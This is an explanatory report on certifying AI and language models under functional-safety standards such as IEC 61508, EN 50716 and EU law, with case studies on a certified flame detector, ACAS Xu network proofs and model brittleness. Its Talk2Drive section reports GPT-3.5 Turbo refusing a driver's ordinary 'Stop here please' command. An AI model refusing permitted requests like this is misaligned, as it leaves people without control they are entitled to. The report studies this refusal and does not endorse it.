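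At every level except D, the AI must finish learning before it goes into service. A model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour its developers tested, so their evidence becomes steadily less relevant. At level D, where the AI cannot affect the safety function, it may keep learning.

The Class II column has no checklist, so developers have to assemble the requirements from existing risk-reduction concepts and the research the report reviews, and an assessor would then have to accept them. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on judgement, because people can disagree about whether a method is good enough.

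The Class III column is strict even for level C. A Class III model that only controls the outlet valve has no part in the shutdown, but it falls in the same column as one that closes the inlet valve because it can change how often the shutdown has to act. However, the report describes its table as an example and states the Class III finding as of its publication date. A technology can move to Class II if researchers develop adequate methods for it. The report also suggests architectures for containing AI, which later sections cover.

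### What the third edition of IEC 61508 changes

The drafts of the third edition turn the technology classes from a suggestion into part of the standard's scope. In February 2025, IEC circulated a draft of Part 1 that applies to Class I without further conditions, and to Class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That provision does not include Class III, which the draft covers only in a note that the concept of an integrity level can apply to the hardware running algorithms of any class.

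The note could cause confusion. A manufacturer could get an industrial computer certified up to SIL 3 and sell it for running a language model. The certificate would cover problems such as failing memory chips and power supplies, but it would not show that the model closes the valve when it should.

The draft of Part 3, on software, instead lists Class I as one item and Classes II and III together as another, and applies to both. So in 2025 this draft included Class III software in its scope, while another part of the standard left it out. Notes on the scope, which IEC also published for comment, refer readers to TR 5469 and the TS 22440 series for details.

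Even under the broader wording, the developer of a Class III component would have no specific requirements to meet, so the difference in wording matters less than it seems to. The foreword to the IEC draft of Part 3 says that the draft covers the use of AI only by referring to outside guidance. That guidance includes the report that found no adequate methods for Class III.

IEC's public abstract for the final text of Part 1 confirms that the scope "includes clarification" on AI by software technology class, and that the related requirements are limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to external guidance. The abstract does not give the wording on Class III. IEC's abstract for Part 3 lists ten technical changes, none about AI.

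Some of those ten changes could still affect AI projects. The rules for reusing existing software, which previously stopped at SIL 2, now extend to systematic capability SC 3 and SC 4. A new annex sets requirements for offline support tools, the programs that engineers use to develop safety software, so a company that uses a model to write or test code will need to study it. Another annex, titled "data driven systems", covers conventional systems that engineers configure with tables and parameters, not machine learning.

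The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the new edition. IEC registered the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026, and voting on Parts 1 and 3 closed on 13 November. National committees can only approve or reject a text at this stage, so its technical content will not change if they approve it. Dates on tracking sites are less reliable. One listing for Part 1 gave 7 September 2026 as the publication date, two months before voting ended.

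### The missing half of the Class II route

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas in TR 5469 into something developers can follow. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes the group behind it as a joint team from the international committees on AI and on functional safety. TS 22440 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469 and applies to all types of AI unless otherwise specified. It also includes details on machine learning and general points on security threats.

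ISO/IEC added the part with the requirements to its work programme on 6 May 2024, under the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. According to ISO/IEC, the examples were at the committee draft stage when the comment period ended on 11 April 2026. A committee draft must still go through at least one more round before publication.

If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, it will allow Class II technology on condition that developers follow requirements that are not yet final. Developers could work from a draft, but they might have to repeat the work if the text changed.

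TS 22440 will also be a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is not yet ready for a full international standard. The main question for a language model will be whether a model of that size can meet the specification's requirements. If it cannot, it stays in Class III, and the specification will not help its developer.

### Railways name language models

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, explicitly lists AI and machine learning in its table of architecture techniques. It advises against using them at SIL 1 and above and makes no recommendation at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1. It is therefore stricter at SIL 1 than the 2010 edition of IEC 61508.

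In April 2026 CENELEC sent its members a draft amendment, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, with comments due by 26 June. The listed publication date of 25 April 2027 is a forecast. The amendment adds guidance and clarifications but no technical requirements, and leaves the existing recommendations unchanged. According to the draft, standards for checking AI in railways are too immature to justify less restrictive rules.

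The draft names large language models as a basis for generative AI, meaning systems that create new text or code. Its examples are all development tasks, such as writing code from a description, creating test cases and comparing test results with what the engineers expected. It also states that the table of architecture techniques does not directly apply to support tools or to producing source code. The table's row on AI therefore does not prevent a railway supplier from using a language model to help write signalling software, but the software itself has to meet the usual requirements.

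An online model can change or disappear while the train it helped to program is still in service. The draft advises developers to record the versions of models and data, and to consider keeping local copies so that they can reproduce the work later.

The draft lists four challenges for machine learning in software that runs on the train or in the signalling system. Its drafters were not confident that existing techniques, or any under development, could solve them.

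The training data must be complete and accurate enough. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot write down all the requirements, for instance when a camera has to recognise obstacles on a track. The data must then include enough cases to make an unfamiliar situation in service sufficiently unlikely. For example, the pictures may show many fallen trees but too few covered in snow.

The trained software is hard to verify. Engineers cannot read its structure, so they do not know how much of its behaviour their tests have covered. They cannot rely on static analysis either.

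Validation is difficult for a related reason. People value machine learning because a model can handle cases that nobody defined in advance, but nobody has written down the correct answers for those cases, so a model may pass every test and still have learned the wrong function.

The remaining challenge covers adversarial attacks and missing causality. A small deliberate change to an input can make a model produce a wrong output, and a model may rely on patterns that only happened to accompany the right answer in its training data. For example, if most pictures of obstacles came from one stretch of track, the model might learn to recognise the track instead of the obstacles.

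Under the draft, developers would still have to use the usual techniques to write the surrounding programs to the required SIL, including the software that trains the model and the platform that runs it. They would also need additional methods for the training process and the trained model, but the draft does not specify them.

### Cars and aircraft

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) applies to AI in road vehicles. It sets its own requirements for conformity and explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems. It also builds on ISO 21448, which covers harm from systems that work as designed but not well enough. A camera system that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no broken part or programming error, so the usual search for faults would find nothing. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers must trace safety requirements through to the AI model and its data, and argue, with evidence, that the remaining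 risk is acceptable. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO uses for urgent needs before a full standard exists. It does not assign an ASIL to a model, and a carmaker cannot convert conclusions reached under it into a SIL for a plant.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published guidance for AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and in November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA extends the V-shaped development process into a W, adding steps for managing data, training the model and verifying what it has learned. Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have jointly drafted a process standard, ED-324/ARP6983. Its first version mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers,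 and models that stop learning before they enter service. A runway detector can be built within those limits, but language models fit them poorly because they learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text.

### What EU law adds

Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a regulator requires them. European product laws set general safety objectives. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has officially cited for a given law, and a manufacturer that follows it can presume that its product meets the objectives the standard covers. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) points out that IEC 61508 does not have this status under any EU directive, although manufacturers use it widely. A SIL certificate can therefore help show that a product complies with the law, but it does not establish compliance on its own.

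The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. For most machines, the manufacturer can assess its own product and declare that it complies. But a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. This is required even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. A notified body must also assess such a system when it is built into a machine, but does not have to assess the rest of the machine.

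If a trained model watched a camera on the machine with the rotating blade and stopped the motor when a hand came too close, it would be ensuring a safety function, and the machine's manufacturer would probably need a notified body. This is uncertain because the regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that continues to learn in the factory, but it is debatable whether it also covers a model whose weights the manufacturer fixed before the sale.

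Under the regulation, control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. These conditions do not prohibit a component that learns in service, but TR 5469 allows such learning only for AI that cannot affect a safety function. A manufacturer could therefore submit such a component for legal assessment without any recognised technical method for showing that it is safe.

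The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the term "safety component", which is broader than a safety function in IEC 61508. It covers components that fulfil a safety function and also any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A model that controlled the vessel's outlet valve would receive no safety credit in the risk calculation, but it could still be a safety component under the Act if its failure endangered people.

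Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, an AI safety component is high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of prohibition, if the product it belongs to is covered by one of the listed EU laws and needs third-party assessment under that law. Pressure equipment is on the list. Safety components used in running critical infrastructure, such as the supply of gas, water and electricity, are also high-risk. Being a safety component is not enough by itself to make a system high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The Act does not set a maximum probability of failure.

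Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Assessors also need time to prepare. In a press release about its own AI attestation, TÜV SÜD noted that the procedures for designating notified bodies under the Act were still under way.

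### An AI certificate is not a SIL certificate

The TÜV companies, which examine many products against IEC 61508, also certify AI systems. Their German association, TÜV-Verband, announced a joint certification programme on 26 November 2026 in *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*. After a pilot phase, the programme will enter regular operation in 2027 and let companies show which quality and safety requirements their AI systems meet in a specific use. The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and a provider of AI for the care sector. A buyer could easily take a TÜV certificate for a factory's AI system to mean that the system may perform a safety function.

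TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025) uses different criteria, based on the AI Act and on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Its examiners check, for example, whether the product is an AI system, whether it involves a prohibited practice, and whether the company is open about third-party involvement. A customer service chatbot could pass without the examiners identifying any hazardous event that it must prevent.

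TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) comes closer to functional safety with its Trusted AI framework, which it developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz and other partners for AI in safety-critical applications. The framework's audit catalogue covers secure software development, ethics and data protection, and "functional trustworthiness", meaning whether a machine-learning system performs well enough for its intended use. A good result could be useful evidence about a model, but it would not meet IEC 61508's requirements for hardware, specification and lifecycle.

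The owner of the pressure vessel can tell the two kinds of certificate apart by their contents. A functional safety certificate for the shutdown's logic would name IEC 61508 or a standard derived from it, state a SIL or systematic capability, and come with failure data for the PFD calculation. A general AI certificate provides no figure for that calculation, so even an excellent one would not provide the risk reduction the vessel needs.

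## Has any learned component been certified for a safety function?

Yes, at least one learned component has been certified as part of a safety device. FM Approvals, the certification arm of the insurer FM, has certified a flame detector for safety functions up to SIL 3. The detector uses a neural network, a learned component made of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers, to help determine whether there is a fire in view. The certificate contains very little about the network. The best evidence about trained networks comes from aviation research, where mathematicians and engineers have proved what some small ones will do.

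### A flame detector rated up to SIL 3

The detector is the FL4000H from General Monitors, now part of MSA Safety. It measures infrared radiation, which many things besides fires also emit. According to General Monitors' *Safety Manual FL4000H and FL4000 Multi-Spectral Infrared Flame Detectors* (2009), the detector's neural network makes it highly immune to false alarms from lightning, reflected sunlight, arc welding and hot objects.

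A network that rejects false alarms can also reject a real fire, so its position in the detector matters. A diagram in MSA Safety's *FL4000 Brochure* (2024) shows it between the processing of the sensor signals and the detector's outputs. One output is an electric current of 4.3 milliamps in normal operation, rising to 20 for an alarm. A plant's shutdown system would read this current, and it is the only output the certificate covers, so the network is part of the safety function.

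FM Approvals' *Certificate of Compliance to IEC 61508* (2024) declares a single detector fit for low-demand use at SIL 1, 2 or 3, with a PFD of 0.000024. Anyone can reproduce that figure from the failure rates on the same page. Dangerous failures that stay hidden occur 1.28 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, and the certificate assumes a test every 90 days, or 2,160 hours. Dangerous failures that the detector notices occur 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, and each puts it out of action for an assumed four hours of repair:

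PFD ≈ (1.28 × 10⁻⁸ × 2,160 ÷ 2) + (2.5 × 10⁻⁶ × 4) ≈ 0.000014 + 0.000010 = 0.000024

These two terms account for the whole PFD, which describes the electronics. As is usual under IEC 61508, the figure excludes fires that the software fails to recognise, so it does not mean that the detector misses one fire in 42,000. General Monitors calls its own failure data a prediction. The PFD alone would fit the SIL 4 band, but a single type B device with a safe failure fraction above 99% can support only SIL 3.

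FM Approvals also lists compliance with Part 3 of the standard, on software, so the assessment covered more than the hardware. It is unclear how the assessors dealt with the trained weights. The certificate does not mention a neural network, its training data or its error rate, and it refers to an approval report from April 2009 for its conditions. That report came almost fifteen years before TR 5469 gave assessors any guidance on AI. The standard's row on AI would not necessarily have prevented certification, because it concerns fault correction.

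Showing that the detector recognises fires requires separate evidence. PROCESS Worldwide's *Flame Detection for the Oil Industry* reports that the Building Research Establishment, a British testing organisation, certified the FL4000H to EN 54-10, the European product standard for flame detectors. Testers can check a task this narrow by lighting a fire and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

A related product, the Gassonic Observer-i, detects the ultrasonic noise of escaping gas. The *Observer i Data Sheet* (2024) lists it as FM certified to IEC 61508 at SIL 3. In classic mode, the alarm depends on a loudness limit set by the user, while in its other mode a neural network distinguishes leaks from background noise. If the SIL 3 rating covers only classic mode, it sets no precedent for learned components. A buyer would have to check the certificate and safety manual to find out whether it also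 covers the network.

### ACAS Xu and the Reluplex proofs

Large commercial aircraft carry a system that warns pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft. Engineers have been developing a newer family of these systems, called ACAS X. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises the aircraft to turn left or right, or reports that there is no conflict.

The developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table with an entry for each combination of sensor measurements. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern that it might not fit in certified aircraft hardware. As an alternative, researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB.

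Each network has 300 units in six hidden layers and handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees a second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees a second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

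Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such tests cannot cover every input to a network that accepts any value in a continuous range. Katz, Barrett and colleagues therefore set out in *Reluplex* (2017) to prove properties for every input in a range.

The method exploits the simplicity of the network's units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the units that output zero are known, the network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, which the standard simplex algorithm can solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of zero and positive outputs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

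Reluplex starts from a property, such as "if the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never clear of conflict", and searches for a counterexample, meaning an input that violates it. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then corrects the mismatch. If it has to correct the same unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Each split narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network, and splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. If the search rules out every case without finding a counterexample, the property holds for the entire range of inputs.

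| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
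| Advice is consistent in a particular situation, such as a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches closely from the left (six properties) | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 counterexample, 1 without an answer |

The researchers judged the 35 counterexamples harmless and the property too strict. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that was already turning might continue to turn even when the other one was far away. The single counterexample in the last row was a real error, where the network's output differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already suggested this error, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

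For an assessor, results like these are much stronger evidence than a test score. But a network could satisfy all ten properties and still give bad advice in a situation none of them describes. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that kept the rounding errors small but could not guarantee a correct proof. The networks were a prototype, and although the proofs could support an application for certification, they are not a certificate.

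### How far the proofs have scaled

Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove the first property for 41 networks. Verification has since become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, with proofs for 139 and counterexamples for the other 47.

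The leading tools now use bound propagation, which sends a whole range of inputs through the network at once and calculates the range of possible outputs. If the entire output range is safe, the network is proven safe for those inputs. But a careless calculation makes the range too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, a and b, that each lie between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b and another computes a − b, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next unit adds them, simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But the b cancels out, leaving 2a, so the true range is only −2 to 2. Better methods keep track of how such values are related. If the range is still too wide to settle the question, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases.

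Researchers have applied these methods to much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu, but they usually ask a much narrower question about them:

| Network in the 2026 competition | Parameters | Inputs that each property covers |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for nine standard control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits on two to six variables |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables |
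| Small image transformer | About 75,000 | Very small changes to one image |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of one image |

A proof about one image and its near copies is of limited use for a safety function, because a camera that watches for people near a machine will see millions of new images that the proof does not cover. For the control tasks, by contrast, three tools settled all 12 problems across the full set of permitted states. The same methods might work for a small learned controller for the pressure vessel, if its developers could also model how the vessel behaves.

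Even the narrow question can take a lot of computation to answer. One set of problems in the competition used image classifiers trained specifically to be easier to verify, and the best tool settled 38 of the 60 problems. This kind of training can also reduce accuracy. One of the classifiers identified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and researchers could prove for only 66% that small changes to the image would not alter its answer.

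Verification tools also make mistakes. In the competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers and the winner gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developer had an AI write the program, a practice known as "vibe coding". A system's developer would have to justify relying on any of these tools before a safety assessor accepted its proof. One long-term aim of the competition's organisers is for tools to produce proofs that another program can check.

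In April 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods as evidence for learned components. Collins has also supplied the competition with three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last. It wants these networks to have properties such as monotonicity, meaning that an estimate should move in the expected direction when a measurement gets worse. Seven tools settled all 62 Collins problems, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. The estimates help airlines plan maintenance and might one day inform pilots in flight. Because they do not bring an aircraft to a safe state, a learned component is easier to introduce here than in a collision warning.

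### From small networks to language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than the simpler neural networks in ACAS Xu. The people who proposed the competition's image transformers had to use fewer layers to make verification feasible. One of these transformers, with 75,000 parameters, classifies only 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with seven billion parameters is more than 90,000 times as large.

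Memory is one obstacle to closing that gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a digit-recognition network with 1.5 MB of weights, and the tool needed about 1.5 GB for its working values. They split a network's weights across two processors without changing the results, but this did not address the working values, which took up most of the memory.

Text creates a separate problem, because someone has to define which inputs the proof will cover. A vocabulary of 50,000 fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ inputs just ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs may, in the worst case, have to try them all. A proof becomes practical only if the inputs follow a structure that a program can reason about, such as a formal grammar.

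The competition does include one set of problems about sentences. In half of them, a network must recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and in the other half it must recognise medical questions. A language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew a box around the resulting lists of numbers, and asked whether the small network classifies every point in the box correctly. It did so for 418 boxes and failed for 662. These proofs cover only the small network, so they would not show whether the language model had converted an unusual sentence into misleading numbers.

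None of the networks that FM Approvals certified or Katz and colleagues analysed is a language model, but a language model can have some of the features that made those cases manageable. The easiest to provide is fixed weights. The flame detector's certificate has had three supplements since 2009, and none describes a change to the network. An operator who keeps a private copy of a language model can also leave it unchanged for fifteen years.

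A narrow task is harder to arrange for a language model. The ACAS Xu networks can only score five advisories. An engineer can instruct a language model to answer only "open" or "close", and conventional software can discard any other answer, but anything the model learned in training might still influence which of the two words it outputs.

Developers also need to know the right answer. Katz and colleagues could compare the networks with the lookup table, and a flame detector's testers know whether they have lit a fire. The right answer is just as clear for a language model that reads pressure measurements, but two experienced engineers might disagree about it when the model reads an operator's note about a strange smell near the inlet valve.

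IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, explains that UK developers can argue for a system's safety from first principles if no established standard or code of practice exists. It recommends caution where the consequences could be severe and the uncertainty is large.

For the pressure vessel, such an argument could be simple. Suppose the model only receives the sentence "The pressure is X bar", where X runs from 0.0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, giving 100 possible inputs. With random word choice switched off and the software and hardware fixed, an engineer could try every input and record every answer. But the engineer could then store the 100 answers in a table and remove the model. The ACAS Xu networks were attractive because they were hundreds of times smaller than the table they replaced, but this model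 would be millions of times larger than its table. A language model would be more useful for reading the operator's note, but nobody can list every note an operator might write.

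## Which requirements does a language model fail?

Suppose a language model reads every note that operators write about the vessel and answers "open" or "close". Conventional software moves the inlet valve accordingly and discards any other answer. Notes are a better test of the model against the SIL 1 requirements than pressure readings, because no table of stored answers could replace a model that reads notes.

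A language model can fail a requirement for three reasons. A failure of principle occurs because the model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that people wrote, so better management cannot remove it. A failure of practice results from how companies usually build and run models today, and a developer could avoid it by working differently. A failure of access occurs when the company that trained the model has the required evidence but does not share it.

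### What can pass

Annex A of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, comments on how each row of the technique tables in IEC 61508-3 applies to AI. It is meant for Class I elements, so it does not test whole neural networks. But many of its comments distinguish software that is the same in every application, such as a matrix arithmetic library, from the trained model, which depends on the application.

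| Technique | Code that runs the model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, strongly typed programming language | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Coding standards and structured programming | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Tracing requirements into the software | As for any software | Difficult where nobody can define the requirement |
| Static analysis | Applicable | More difficult, and less informative |
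| Formal proof | Possible for portions of the code | Hardly possible for the whole application |
| Limits on size and complexity | Applicable | Needs new measures, such as the number of units or layers |
| Worst-case execution time | Applicable | Applicable |
| Version control | Applicable | Applicable |

The hardware is the easiest part to certify, because the SIL 1 calculation is the same whatever software the hardware runs. TR 5469 mentions a certified tool, TensorRT, that converts a trained model into a form that runs efficiently. Such a tool may preserve the model's behaviour, but it does not make that behaviour safe.

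### Specification and traceability

The vessel's owner could easily write some of the precise, testable requirements that SIL 1 demands, including the maximum length of a note, the two permitted answers, the response time and what happens if the text is missing. It is hard to specify which notes mean that the valve should close. A requirement such as "Close the valve if the note indicates a dangerous leak" leaves the model to decide which notes those are.

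TR 5469 gives a similar example from road traffic. A car must detect all pedestrians, but its developers would struggle to list every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. Standards for protective sensors partly solve this problem by breaking the detection of a person down into measurable requirements. For instance, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a set tolerance, whatever technology is used. There is no comparable unit for measuring how alarming a sentence is.

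This is a failure in principle, but it is partly due to the task. If two experienced engineers disagree about a note, a programmer writing the rules by hand would not have a complete specification either. When engineers can write a complete specification, they can usually implement it as a conventional program and do without the model.

A language model fails the traceability requirement because no identifiable group of its weights implements a given rule, such as the one about smells. In conventional software, a programmer can point to the line that closes the valve at 2.6 bar. The draft railway amendment from iTeh Standards notes that machine learning does not break system requirements down into components in this way.

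It is therefore hard to correct one behavior without affecting others. If the model overlooks notes about smells, its developers can train it on more of these notes, but TR 5469 warns that data added to deal with one risk can affect how the model handles the others. The model might get better at catching notes about smells but worse at catching notes about hissing noises. The developers can still trace each requirement to training examples and tests, which is useful evidence but does not show how the model meets the requirement.

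### Structure and test coverage

The standard highly recommends modular design at every level, and the software around the model can follow this. The model itself has layers, but they do not divide the task into parts such as "recognise a leak" and "judge its severity". The weights therefore fail this requirement in principle, although interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, could reduce the failure.

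Under TR 5469, a language model could in theory be treated as Class I if people could fully explain its behaviour. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, judge that attempts to interpret language models have had generally limited success so far. Partial results are still useful, because an assessor could reject a model if researchers found that it closed the valve because of the operator's name at the bottom of the note. Approving a model on such evidence is much harder, because an explanation of one answer leaves the others unexplained. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, since an explanation can be clear and coherent but inaccurate.

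Formal proofs do not yet fill this gap, because verification tools cannot handle a model with billions of parameters that reads free text.

A language model can pass the test coverage requirement too easily. SIL 1 requires tests that enter every part of the program. The code that runs a language model repeats the same arithmetic for every input and has few branches, so testing it on a handful of notes can exercise nearly all of it. The developers could therefore report almost complete coverage without testing any notes about leaks.

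Coverage is informative for conventional software because the structure of the code tends to match the structure of the problem. If the program has one limit at 2.6 bar, tests just below and just above it are good evidence of how the program behaves at all other pressures. TR 5469 notes that most AI built from data lacks this match, which makes many existing test techniques inefficient or even ineffective. The model therefore meets the wording of the SIL 1 requirement but fails its purpose, which is also a failure of principle.

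Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, reaches the same conclusion about trained neural networks in general, though the article does not discuss language models. The techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, whose internal structure nobody can analyse. Statistical methods are possible in theory, but their use for safety software is controversial.

### Why randomness is not the main obstacle

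People often object to language models because their answers vary. The owner can prevent most of this variation by freezing the weights and having the software always choose the highest-scoring text fragment.

Rounding remains a smaller source of variation. Computers round numbers, so the result of a long addition can depend slightly on the order of the terms. Graphics processors, the chips that usually run language models, may change that order when they handle a different number of requests together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last digit can then change the answer if the two best fragments have nearly equal scores. In a test for *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a model processed the same prompt in five different groupings. The output changed at the 58th fragment when the group contained eight identical copies, while the other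 groupings gave the same output as the prompt on its own.

The chips themselves do not behave randomly. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a graphics processor repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times and gets exactly the same result each time. Engineers can therefore make the whole model repeatable by fixing the order of the calculations. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this a "tractable engineering problem".

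Making answers repeatable slows down a computer that many people share. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 931 fragments a second for eleven simultaneous requests. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use slower calculations, and the speed fell to 415. The paper proposes generating text the fast way, rechecking it with a fixed order of calculation, and going back if the two versions differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back. The vessel's owner could avoid most of this trouble by running a private copy that handles one note at a time.

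The owner would also have to keep the same kind of hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the number and type of processors and the batch size, even with random sampling turned off. The lack of repeatability therefore comes from how the model is run and can be avoided.

*A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) stresses, in a discussion of factory control, that a repeatable model can still be dangerous. If such a model keeps the valve open after a note about a gas leak, it will do so every time it receives that exact note. The bigger problem is predicting what it will do if the operator misspells a word.

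Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured this sensitivity on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They added typos and spaces, put extra characters around the questions and reworded them. Reviewers found that 99.8% of the changed questions they checked still contained all the crucial information. The table shows the average loss of accuracy under the most harmful change of each kind:

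| Model | Changes to words, such as typos | Extra characters around the question | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 | 9.3% | 0.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4% | 21.6% | 0.0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 ran without random sampling, so its losses are unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made it look worse, and both companies have since released stronger models. Exam questions also differ from operators' notes. Still, the larger models were about as sensitive to typos as the smaller ones, which suggests that size alone does not solve the problem.

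Developers can reduce the sensitivity. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variations and found that those with better average results were also more stable when the style changed. For a safety function, though, developers need to know which notes could still flip the answer, and a better average does not identify them.

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) found that a tiny disturbance in a model's early layers, such as a rounding error, either dies out or grows rapidly. The threshold between these outcomes depends on the input, so a large safety margin on one input does not guarantee a margin on the next. *Chaos in reason* (2026) also reports signs of deterministic chaos, in which fixed rules turn very small differences into large ones. For free text, this sensitivity is a failure in principle, even when nobody has crafted the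 input to cause trouble.

### Response time and the Talk2Drive experiment

A safety function has to act in time. Feakins and colleagues tested the speed and choices of four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system that lets a driver control a car by voice. A program called Whisper turns the driver's speech into text. A language model receives the text with a prompt for the current situation and selects a script that operates the vehicle, for example to change lanes or stop.

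For each model, the researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop microphone, ten each for motorway, intersection and parking scenarios. They switched off the models' memory of earlier runs and compared each choice with that of a simple keyword-matching program.

| Model | Mean time from speech to command | Longest time | Same choice as the keyword program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
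| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 86 metres in GPT-5.2's mean time and almost three kilometres in Gemini's longest time. Whisper accounted for 1.2 to 1.6 seconds of the mean. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview but gave up because it was too slow.

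When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. In another case, the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, but Whisper passed on an empty text, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the script for a change to the left lane.

The agreement figures measure how closely the models matched the keyword program, which can be wrong too, so they are not accuracy scores. For "Please speed up", the program and all four models chose a change to the left lane. Where a model disagreed with the program, its choice may have fit the driver's request better. The transcriptions also varied between runs, so the models did not all receive the same text.

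Feakins and colleagues say the experiment proves that these failures can occur but included too few commands to show how often. They conclude that models which reason at length before answering are "entirely unsuitable" for automotive use. That goes further than their evidence, which is one slow model and one abandoned test. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several years old, so its refusal to stop is weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse.

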